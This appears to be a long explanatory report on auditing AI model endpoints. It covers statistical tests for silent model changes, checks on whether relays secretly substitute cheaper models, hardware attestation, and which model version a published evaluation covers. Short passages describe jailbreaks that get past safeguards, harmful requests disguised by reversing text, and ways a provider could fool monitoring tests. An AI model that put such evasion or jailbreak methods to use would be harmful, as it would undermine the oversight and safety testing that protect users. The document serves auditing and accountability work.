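Whether B3IT works also depends on the provider. In an earlier search of 93 endpoints, the researchers found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's own API but none through Amazon's Bedrock after almost 15,000 requests. Suzuki similarly found that Claude Haiku 4.5's answers varied much less on Bedrock. A very consistent service is good for users, but B3IT can't monitor it without border inputs.

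The researchers monitored 53 of those 93 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the logprob study, but the two studies used different endpoints and rules, and eight changes is a small sample.

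In this study, unlike the earlier one, a public record confirmed one of the changes. According to its changelog, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on 29 January 2026 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many weights. B3IT detected the switch without any information from the company. The researchers suspect that changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at two other companies were similar replacements, because Together AI had redirected requests for that model around the same time, but they found no confirmation.

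### Behavioral fingerprints and continuous checking

Unlike B3IT, which needs new prompts for every model, Stability Monitor (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*) uses one fixed set of prompts for all models. It sends an endpoint 800 short requests drawn from this set. Another program turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The 800 embeddings together form a fingerprint.

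To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

energy distance = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

X and X′ are embeddings from the old fingerprint, Y and Y′ are embeddings from the new one, and ‖X − Y‖ is the distance between two embeddings. The formula follows the same logic as the MMD but measures the distance between responses instead of their similarity. A permutation test then gives a p-value.

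The system makes a new fingerprint every few hours and compares it with the first one. Checking this often would normally produce many false alarms, for the reason given earlier for daily tests. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this problem in software that monitors AI evaluations. A conventional 5% test, repeated after every observation, gave a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

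Stability Monitor avoids this with e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet that the endpoint has changed. If it hasn't, the bet makes no profit on average, so a tester who keeps reinvesting the winnings is unlikely ever to become rich. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the exact guarantee, which follows from Ville's inequality. If the endpoint hasn't changed and the tester multiplies the e-values together as they arrive, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the tester reports a change only when the product reaches 20.

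A p-value can be converted into an e-value with a formula called a calibrator, as *E-values* (2019) explains. One common choice is:

e = 1 / (2√p)

A p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of 2.2, and a p-value of 0.60 becomes 0.65, which reduces the product. Suppose five fingerprints in a row give p-values of 0.60, 0.30, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02. The running product of their e-values is 0.65, 0.59, 2.1, 10.4 and 36.8, so the alarm comes at the fifth fingerprint. A conventional 5% test would have given an alarm at the third, but this method is slower because it allows users to keep checking indefinitely.

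The guarantee requires each new e-value to average at most 1 given everything seen so far. Stability Monitor compares every fingerprint with the same baseline, which makes this condition hard to meet. An unusual baseline will tend to lower all the later p-values, even if the endpoint hasn't changed. Leshin and colleagues do not explain how their system handles this or report a measured false-alarm rate, so the 5% guarantee may not fully apply to it.

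### What Stability Monitor found

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on a model they hosted themselves. It detected a change of model family, a version upgrade, new serving software and 8-bit quantization, each at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 hourly fingerprints to detect a subtle change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, which would raise the share of "yes" answers from 81% to 84% in the "yes" and "no" example.

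They also monitored Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at several providers in November 2025. Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while almost every fingerprint from the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm. DeepInfra is unlikely to have replaced the model several times a day. It may have sent requests to groups of machines with different setups, leaving the system no single normal behavior to track.

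In December 2025, the system flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. This is good evidence that the system detects real changes, including ones that leave the model's weights untouched.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | Requests per check | Cost per year, hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 250, up to 50 tokens each | $146 |
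| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | 10, one token each | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Temperature near 0 and a visible first token | 15, one token each | $2.20 |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800, a few tokens each | Not published |

The first two costs are again for checks spread over ten hours, while B3IT's is for a full check every hour. Cheaper endpoints cost less to monitor than the one assumed here, and hourly B3IT checks would average $0.52 a year for the 53 endpoints in the field study.

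Logprob tracking is the best choice where it works, but only 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach (23%) returned logprobs. Providers can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

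B3IT needs a temperature near zero, which many current models no longer allow, especially those that reason before answering. A tester can still look for border inputs at a higher temperature, but those inputs are less sensitive. Some endpoints also hide the model's reasoning, including the first token, which made B3IT impossible on two Bedrock endpoints for OpenAI's open models. GPT-6 Astra neither returns logprobs nor accepts a custom temperature, so its users have to rely on the more expensive tests that compare text.

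### Changes that these tests miss

The most sensitive tests check only the first token, so they can miss a change that appears later in an answer. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider shortening answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop early, though they consider such changes rare. Logprobs may also fail to reveal a fault in the sampling code, such as the bug that made Claude drop its most probable token. If an API calculates logprobs before sampling, they would look normal even when the text was wrong. B3IT and Model Equality Testing would detect such faults better because they examine the tokens users receive.

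Faults that affect a small share of requests are hard to detect with any of the four methods. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. A tester who sent one request an hour would have had about a 17% chance of getting at least one misrouted answer in a day, and one odd answer among 24 would barely change an average. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test for open models that has more power than earlier ones when a provider sends only part of the traffic to a quantized copy. That part must still be fairly large, and the tester needs a trusted copy of the weights.

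A fixed prompt such as "x" can't reveal a change that affects only other inputs, such as Fable 5's hidden safeguard or ChatGPT's rerouting of sensitive conversations. A tester who suspects such a change has to include prompts that might trigger it, and needs samples from before it took effect.

A provider could also evade the tests. It could recognize a prompt like "x" and answer it from an old copy of the model, or return stored logprobs from the old version. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would create inconsistencies elsewhere and damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That may deter most companies. Testers can also make evasion harder by changing their prompts and hiding them among ordinary requests.

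Detecting a change doesn't reveal its cause or whether users should care about it. New chips and a new model can both trigger an alarm, and a method that can detect a single training step will also detect many changes that don't matter. The sensible response to an alarm is to run a regression test on real tasks. A company that did this could afford to check its endpoint every hour, since it would pay for the larger test only after an alarm.

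Logprob tracking, B3IT and Stability Monitor all compare an endpoint with its own past. *KBF* (2026) excludes them from its comparison of methods for auditing resellers of model access because a tester may not be able to collect a stable history of the claimed model from a reseller. Even a stable history would show only that the endpoint has not changed since the first sample. The tests would not detect a cheaper model that the provider had substituted before then.

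## Checking which model an endpoint serves

Comparing an endpoint's current output with its output from March can show that something changed after March, but it cannot detect a substitution made before the first sample. To detect that, a tester needs a trusted reference, a source of answers known to come from the named model, such as a private copy. The tester can use the same statistics, but a difference from this reference shows that the endpoint does not reproduce the named model and may never have done so.

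Outsiders can get this reference from the published weights if the model is open, but only from the developer's own service if it is closed. They can use that service to check a company that resells GPT-6 Astra, but not to check OpenAI, because all the genuine answers they can get come from OpenAI or a company it supplies.

### Asking the model its name

A model asked "Who are you?" gives a name from its training or its system prompt, because it can't examine its own weights. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put such questions to four open models and to 8-bit copies of them, 500 times each. The answers gave only the model family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked directly about their size or numerical precision, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and often refused or invented a figure. A seller who replaced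 a large Llama model with a small one would therefore probably pass this check.

A system prompt can also change the name in a model's output. Cai and colleagues used system prompts to identify Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models as Meta's LLaMA. All three became much less likely to output their correct names, although some occasionally contradicted the prompt. Neither a correct nor an incorrect name therefore proves whether the endpoint serves the genuine model. A seller could also detect questions about the model's identity and forward only those to the genuine model. The model name in the response's metadata is also unreliable, because the seller can write anything there.

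### Testing a relay against the official service

Most audits of model identity concern relays, which are gateways that resell access to other companies' models. Customers use relays because they are cheaper, accept more forms of payment or serve regions where the developer doesn't sell. A relay can read and alter everything that passes through it, and it can increase its profit by charging for an expensive model and serving a cheaper one.

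*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an inexpensive test based on which options a model tends to pick when the choice is arbitrary. Five prompts each ask for a choice from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. The reference is 1,000 answers to each prompt, usually from the developer's API. An audit compares these with 50 answers to each prompt from the relay, which takes 250 requests.

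For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of answers:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The expected counts assume that the relay and the reference model give each answer at the same rate. Suppose the reference model answers "red" rather than "blue" 400 times out of 1,000, and the relay answers "red" 35 times out of 50. The pooled rate is 41.4%, so the expected number of "red" answers from the relay is about 21. The statistic is 17.7, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

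The five prompts produce five p-values, which the Cauchy combination test merges into one:

T = (1/5) Σ_j tan[π(½ − p_j)]
p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

A very small p-value becomes a very large number in this sum, while a p-value near one half adds almost nothing. Suppose the other four prompts show no difference, with p-values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The method raises any p-value below 0.0001 to 0.0001, and the combined p-value is 0.0005. One revealing prompt is therefore enough to detect a difference, which matters because two models may respond similarly to most of the others.

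Miao and colleagues substituted each of 16 models for each of the others. For all 240 substitutions, the average p-value was far lower than for endpoints serving the advertised model. Even for the most similar pair, with Tencent's Hy3 served as GLM-5.3, it was about 0.005. For the four models in their cost analysis, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting the reference cost at most $0.96.

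The same data can suggest which model the relay uses instead. If a candidate substitute answers "red" 90% of the time and the genuine model 40%, a relay that returns 70% "red" may be sending 60% of requests to the substitute. In simulations of full substitution, the method picked the right substitute from 15 candidates 98% of the time with only five answers per prompt. But it can't identify a model that isn't among the candidates.

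The test's main weakness is its sensitivity to settings. Miao and colleagues kept the genuine model and changed only settings such as the system prompt or output format. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, but DeepSeek's Flash model passed at most 1% after moderate ones, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. A relay that serves the genuine model but adds a short instruction could therefore fail nearly every audit. The researchers tested only endpoints whose models they knew, so they didn't measure how often commercial relays substitute models.

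### Audits of relays on the market

Three other teams have audited commercial services. They used different tests and chose different sellers, so their results are not estimates of the same rate.

| Audit | Services tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models* | 24 endpoints at three unofficial services | 11 (46%) |
| *KBF* | 28 endpoints on six platforms | 7 (25%) |
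| Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers* | 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both | 9 (45%) |

Zhang and colleagues studied what they call shadow APIs, services that resell access to closed models in regions the developers don't serve, without disclosing where they send requests. The team identified 17 of these services and found their addresses in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the team wrote its paper.

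In late 2025 the team tested eight models at each of three services. It used LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to the closest model in a database. On 11 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. GPT-4o mini at one service looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. At two services, DeepSeek's reasoning model looked like the version that does not reason.

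Some of these matches are hard to believe. Two services' GPT-5 endpoints resembled GLM-4 9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 points below OpenAI's own endpoint on a difficult mathematics competition, which a model of that size is very unlikely to do. Other endpoints advertised as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini matched the larger GPT-4o and GPT-5, but a seller trying to save money would have little reason to substitute a larger model.

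The error rate of LLMmap is also in dispute. In Zhang and colleagues' trials with known models, it wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. *KBF*, which promotes a rival method, reports that it wrongly flagged 5 of 16. At that rate, seven or eight of the 24 endpoints would fail even if every seller were honest. The share of endpoints with a substituted model could therefore be considerably lower than the 46% that failed the fingerprint test.

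The benchmark scores are stronger evidence that customers were not getting the official service. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three services. LLMmap still matched all three to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers used the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. If so, a test that only identifies the model would not have detected the drop in accuracy.

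The services also distorted safety research. On one set of harmful requests, disguised by reversing the text, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the unofficial versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who used one of these services would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was.

*KBF* instead uses questions about numerical facts so obscure that a model barely knows them or repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. These mistakes help identify a model because another model is unlikely to make the same ones. The tester first records the genuine model's answers and measures how often they change when the questions are repeated. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they changed 1.3% of the time, while the answers from one platform's "Claude Sonnet 4.6" differed from the recorded ones 43.8% of the time.

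In tests with known models, this method detected all 155 substitutions that would make commercial sense and flagged none of the 16 endpoints that served the advertised model. It also gave no false alarms in 30 trials with altered system prompts and settings, a clear advantage over Miao and colleagues' method. But its designers ran these tests themselves. An audit of GPT-6 Astra also costs about $0.67. Of the seven commercial endpoints the method flagged, six were advertised as Claude models, and two of those six were close to the threshold for flagging. It flagged none of the six endpoints advertised as GPT-5.4.

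In the most recent study, Wu and colleagues chose 25 questions for each of two models that the genuine model answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They asked each question five times through every relay and through the official API. One relay's "Claude Opus 5" got 41% right, compared with 100% for the official model, and did about as badly when they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Another relay scored only 5.6 points below the official API on GPT-6 Astra and matched it in the second round, but its first result also counts as a flag.

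Seven of the 35 relay and model combinations tested twice gained or lost a flag. One relay that had matched the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round was almost 25 points behind it in the second. Wu and colleagues did not retest the official API against itself in the same way, so they don't know how many of these changes were due to chance. Their test also treats five answers to the same question as independent, which makes small differences look more significant than they are.

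Low prices are a weak warning sign. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of ten that charged the same or more (p = 0.07). In the *KBF* study, seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one. Zhang and colleagues, however, found no relation between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy. Paying more may improve a customer's chances of getting the genuine service, but it doesn't replace testing.

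None of these audits can prove that a seller replaced the model. Five relays in Wu and colleagues' sample reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Adding instructions of that length could greatly change the answers even if the model stayed the same. One of these relays, which charged for the extra tokens, got only 42% of the Claude Opus 5 questions right. It might have used another model, added hidden text, or both. It might also have inflated the token count without adding any text.

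### Quantized and partly substituted models

A seller can also save money by serving an 8-bit copy of an open model, which differs only slightly from the original and is much harder to notice. Cai and colleagues tested common detection methods on such copies. They first trained software to recognize whether the original or the copy had written a text. In earlier research, similar software had distinguished different models about 98% of the time and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues' software was right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing.

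Benchmarks were little better at distinguishing the copies from the originals, because the copies were almost as capable. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored 33.2% and the original 29.6%. A seller could hide a somewhat larger gap by not disclosing the temperature, since the sampling settings could then explain a low score.

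Comparing exact outputs has the opposite problem, because it would reject honest sellers. Even with greedy decoding, the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched those of Cai and colleagues' local copies of the models on 100 prompts. Different hardware and software are enough to cause such mismatches.

Partial substitution is harder still to detect. If a seller sends a share s of requests to a substitute, the distribution of its answers is:

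P_mixed = (1 − s) P_genuine + s P_substitute

Measured by the MMD, which Model Equality Testing uses, the difference between this mixture and the genuine model is s² times the difference for full substitution. If full substitution gives an MMD of 0.06, sending one request in five to the substitute gives 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.0024, which random variation easily hides. Consistent with this, Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy, Model Equality Testing flagged the mixture hardly more often than it would flag an endpoint serving only the genuine model.

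A substitute is easier to detect the more it differs from the genuine model. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, their question-based test always detected Claude Haiku 4.5 when it replaced a quarter of Claude Opus 5's answers. But when GPT-6 Luna replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers, the test detected it in only 4% of simulations, and when Luna replaced half, the test still missed it in more than a fifth. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions using answers from the same substitutes. A seller who mixes in a similar but cheaper model from the same family could save a good deal of money with little risk of detection.

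A tester who has a copy of the weights can use logprobs to detect small differences in the weights an endpoint serves, but a seller can prevent this by not returning logprobs. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to outsiders is reliable against a seller determined to evade it.

### Hardware attestation

Stronger evidence requires the provider's cooperation. Attestation is hardware-signed evidence of which software, and possibly which weights, a server has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the server's owner can't read or alter while it runs. When the environment starts, the hardware calculates a hash of its loaded contents, a short string that changes if any bit of the data changes. The hardware signs the hash with a key from the chip's manufacturer. A user checks the signature and compares the hash with the one expected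 for the named model.

The evidence must also be tied to the user's request. Otherwise a provider could show a valid certificate from one server and answer from another. The usual remedy is to end the encrypted connection inside the protected environment, so that only the attested software can read the prompt and reply to it.

Nvidia's recent data-center chips support this, and the slowdown appears modest. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one such chip with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced the output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%. With a single request, it reduced the output by 15%. The wait for the first token rose by between 9% and 16%, or at most 11 milliseconds. The slowdown may be different for a large model spread over many chips.

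Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design. The user must also know what the hash identifies. If the serving software is secret, its hash can show only that the software hasn't changed, so Cai and colleagues argue that it should be open source. The weights can stay secret, as long as someone trustworthy has confirmed which model the weights' hash belongs to.

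Signed responses would be a simpler remedy for relays. In proposals described by Wu and colleagues, the developer signs the answer together with details of how it was produced. If the signature covers the model name and the text, a relay can't replace either without invalidating the signature. The customer then no longer has to trust the relay, but still has to trust the developer.

### Cryptographic proofs and recomputed tokens

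A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust special hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that running the committed weights on the user's prompt produces that answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the user can check it without learning anything else about the weights. The user has to trust the mathematics, the original commitment and the software that checks the proof, but not the provider's servers.

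Proving that billions of multiplications were correct takes the provider far more computation than doing them. Cai and colleagues judged in 2025 that this overhead was still substantial for large models and that trusted hardware was more promising. Some researchers have proposed protocols that check less. One of these, SVIP, is designed for open models and uses a secret task to help check the model's hidden representations, which are the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer.

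A third approach is to recompute the answer. Software generates the random numbers used in sampling from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. In the earlier example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.73 and "no" 0.27. If the next random number is 0.60, the software picks "yes", because 0.60 is below 0.73. With the same random number, a substitute model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.50 would produce "no". An auditor who knows the seed and has the weights can repeat this step for every token and compare the results with the endpoint's answer.

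Rounding differences can still change a token when the random number falls very close to the boundary, so the auditor has to compare the number of mismatches with the number an honest provider's hardware would produce. Giving the auditor's copy of the model the provider's text up to each token also helps, because one mismatch then doesn't affect later comparisons. According to Wu and colleagues, Token-DiFR compares tokens with a trusted reference in this way, using the same seeds on both sides.

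Recomputation needs no special hardware on the provider's side, and the auditor can check a small random sample of answers. But the auditor has to run the full model, and the result covers only the sampled requests. Customers also have to trust the auditor's copy of the weights. For a closed model, the developer would have to give the weights to an outside auditor or let one work on its premises. OpenAI's former seed setting was not enough for this because users never had the weights.

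Developers of closed models could offer attestation or cryptographic proofs without publishing their weights. In 2025, Cai and colleagues wrote that the main barrier to attestation was whether providers would be willing to offer it. The relay audits of 2026 relied on no such evidence from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, only on the assumption that the companies' own services were genuine.

### From the weights that ran to the weights that were tested

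Even if a developer attested every answer, a customer would know the hash of the weights that produced it, but not whether a safety institute had tested those weights. If the developer replaced the model after the test, the attestation would still be valid and would contain the new hash.

For customers to verify that an evaluation report covers the weights they are using, the test and the service have to refer to the same published hash of those weights. The developer would publish the hash before the evaluation. The evaluator would require attestation during the tests and include the hash in its report, and customers would compare it with the hash attached to the answers they receive. If the evaluator tested an endpoint without attestation, customers could still verify which weights they were using, but not whether the report was about those weights.

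The commitment would also have to cover more than the weights. Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard, for example, would have left a hash of the stored weights unchanged. A hash of the entire serving stack would reveal such a change, but it would also change with every harmless software fix. The developer would then have to publish each new version, and someone would have to decide whether old test results still applied.

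## Which version a published evaluation describes

Without a published hash, readers of an evaluation report must rely on its description of the tested model. The result applies to the service they use only if the evaluator tested the same weights in a similar serving stack. In some prominent cases, the tested and public versions had nearly the same name but performed very differently.

### Tested models that the public could not use

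In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Ahmed Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said in an announcement quoted by Willison that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. That score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But Meta had released a different version, and users soon noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on LMArena.

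LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score, in which the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also changed its policies and added the released version to the site, where it did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

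Meta had called the version experimental, so its announcement was accurate. But developers couldn't download that version, and its score was weak evidence of how the downloadable version would perform.

In December 2024, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on visual puzzles, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on its ARC-AGI-1 test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize repeated the test and got 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The test has 100 puzzles, so the gap between 75.7% and 53% is about 3.5 times its standard error, which is too large to explain by chance.

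ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences that OpenAI had described between the released o3 and the earlier preview. The released o3 was a different model, accepted images, had less computing power available for each answer, and had further training for chat and other products. The preview's training data had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on it. Because all five changed together, outsiders can't separate their effects. ARC Prize added a notice to its December report explaining that the released o3 was not the model it had tested. The 87.5% score sometimes quoted for o3 belongs to the preview, which the public never received.

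The April results also depended heavily on the effort setting. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 21% at low effort and about twice that at medium. At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. If ARC Prize had counted the missing answers as wrong, the score would have been about 30%. ARC Prize left the high-effort runs off its leaderboard, partly because the puzzles answered first tended to be easier.

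### Two checkpoints under one name

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint, a version of the weights saved later in training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a second simulation that the earlier checkpoint had failed.

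AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what AI can do. This is plausible, but each checkpoint had only ten attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 would occur about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Reliably detecting a rise from 30% to 60% would take about 40 attempts with each checkpoint, by the earlier formula for success rates. The newer checkpoint's success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely.

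Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A partner that relied on the April result could therefore have underestimated the model it was using. AISI's posts give no identifier for either checkpoint, so the partner would have had to ask Anthropic which result applied.

AISI is more precise about its test conditions. In a separate set of shorter cybersecurity tasks, it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. It includes this limit when it explains what a result means, and it warns that results under the limit understate what the models can do. With the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

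### Scores that include another model's answers

Claude Fable 5 passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so evaluators had to decide which model's answers to count. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some wanted a "pure" score for Fable 5 alone, while others wanted a "practical" score that included refusals and fallbacks.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, gave Fable 5 a practical score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index in June and stated that it had used maximum effort with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Opus answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% is a share of sessions rather than benchmark tasks, and a benchmark with many advanced science questions is more likely to trigger the classifiers than everyday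 use, so the two figures are compatible.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a classifier flags 8 of them. Fable 5 gets 69 of the other 92 right, and Opus gets 4 of the 8 flagged ones right. The evaluator could report any of three scores:

- 75%, leaving out the flagged questions
- 73%, counting Opus's answers
- 69%, counting the flagged questions as failures

A customer who has turned on the fallback should use the second figure, and one who hasn't should use the third. The first describes Fable 5 alone, but only on questions the classifiers allow, so it can't show how well the model would do on flagged ones.

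The version of the benchmark also matters. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5.1 at 66, with the fallback producing about 4% of the output tokens, and reported a gain of 4 points over Fable 5. It now listed Fable 5 at 62, about 3 points lower than in June, so comparing the new score with the June one would have shown a gain of only about 1 point. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises the mix of tests in its index, which can change the score of an unchanged model.

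### Testing with safeguards off

Safety evaluators often have good reason to test a version that the public can't use. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, evaluators can't tell whether it could have helped. An attacker might get past the safeguards with a jailbreak, and the company might later loosen them without changing the weights. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) therefore tells companies to give evaluation teams access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" model that has not learned to refuse. It also requires separate tests of how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and similar attacks.

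The risk from the public service depends on how often the model completes a harmful task with its safeguards off and how often a jailbreak gets past those safeguards. If these rates are 60% and 5%, an attacker using the public service succeeds in 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% of attempts. Quoting the 60% alone would greatly exaggerate the danger of one attempt. But an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once, so the result with safeguards off still matters to the public.

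Such a result does not show how often the public service refuses harmless requests or how it behaves in ordinary conversation. It may also exaggerate what an attacker could do outside the test. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended systems.

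### What a report should record

Security guidance for companies already covers some of the details an evaluation report needs. *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, part of a standard from the software security nonprofit OWASP, warns that hosted models may change behavior without notice. It tells companies to record each model's provider, endpoint, identifier, version and any fallback or routing, and to repeat security tests after a change before continuing high-risk uses. An evaluation report needs these model details and several more. Some examples in the table come from earlier sections.

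| Item | What to record | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Identifier requested and identifier returned | Two Mythos Preview checkpoints completed 3 and 6 of 10 attacks |
| Date | First and last day of testing | GPT-4o in ChatGPT had three configurations within six days |
| Access route | Developer's API, cloud service, gateway or app | Claude Haiku 4.5's answers varied on 31 of 70 prompts through one route and 2 through another |
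| System prompt | Full text, or "unknown" | Old instructions in Grok's prompt led to antisemitic posts |
| Reasoning effort and token limit | Exact settings | o4-mini's score doubled from low to medium effort |
| Tools | Tools, agent software and their versions | An agent rejected correct GPT-4 answers because of their format |
| Safeguards | On, off or reduced | Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5 on a coding test |
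| Fallback | Substitute model and its share of the answers | Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of Fable 5's tasks |
| Missing answers | Left out, retried or counted as wrong | o3's high-effort score could be 82% or about 30% |

Testers outside the company can't always find out everything on this list. For instance, they usually can't see a chat product's whole system prompt. Writing "unknown" is still better than leaving the item out, because readers then know that a difference in the prompt could explain a different result.

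### Repeating a study after the model is gone

Researchers can repeat a test on a hosted model only while the provider keeps the snapshot available, and for some models OpenAI promises just three months' notice before a shutdown. After the shutdown, they can send the same prompts to a successor, but if the result differs, they can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new model behaves differently. Outsiders could never repeat the December 2024 test of o3 because OpenAI did not release the preview.

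*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a post by the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, analyzes 143 changelogs that five developers published between October 2023 and January 2025. It reports that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate than the first releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematics, but it does not specify whether these are relative increases or percentage points. A model that first solved 50% of the mathematics problems would reach about 66% if the increase is relative and 82% if it is in percentage points. Even the smaller gain would make a paper about the first release a poor guide to the updated model.

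Averages like these can hide declines, and changelogs leave out silent updates. Neither shows how often published findings fail to replicate. But a finding can change completely, as it did when Kirgis and colleagues repeated a test of ChatGPT-5.

Researchers can reduce the damage by publishing their prompts, raw answers and scoring software, as ARC Prize does for its public puzzles. Others can then look for scoring errors even after the model is gone. If Chen and colleagues had saved only GPT-4's scores, nobody could later have separated its formatting problems from its programming mistakes. But saved answers can't show what the model would have done with a different prompt. Researchers who need to test new prompts later can also run the study on an open model, whose weights anyone can store indefinitely.

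The EU code requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that others can get consistent results with the same data, software and conditions. It suggests using publicly available APIs as one way to show this. That works only while the API offers the same snapshot and the provider doesn't make large changes to the serving stack.

### What the EU code requires after a change

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models. Companies can voluntarily sign the code of practice to help demonstrate that they comply. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta declined.

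The European Commission's guidelines normally treat a company's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, not as a new model. This includes fine-tuning after release, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The company therefore has to keep its existing documentation up to date.

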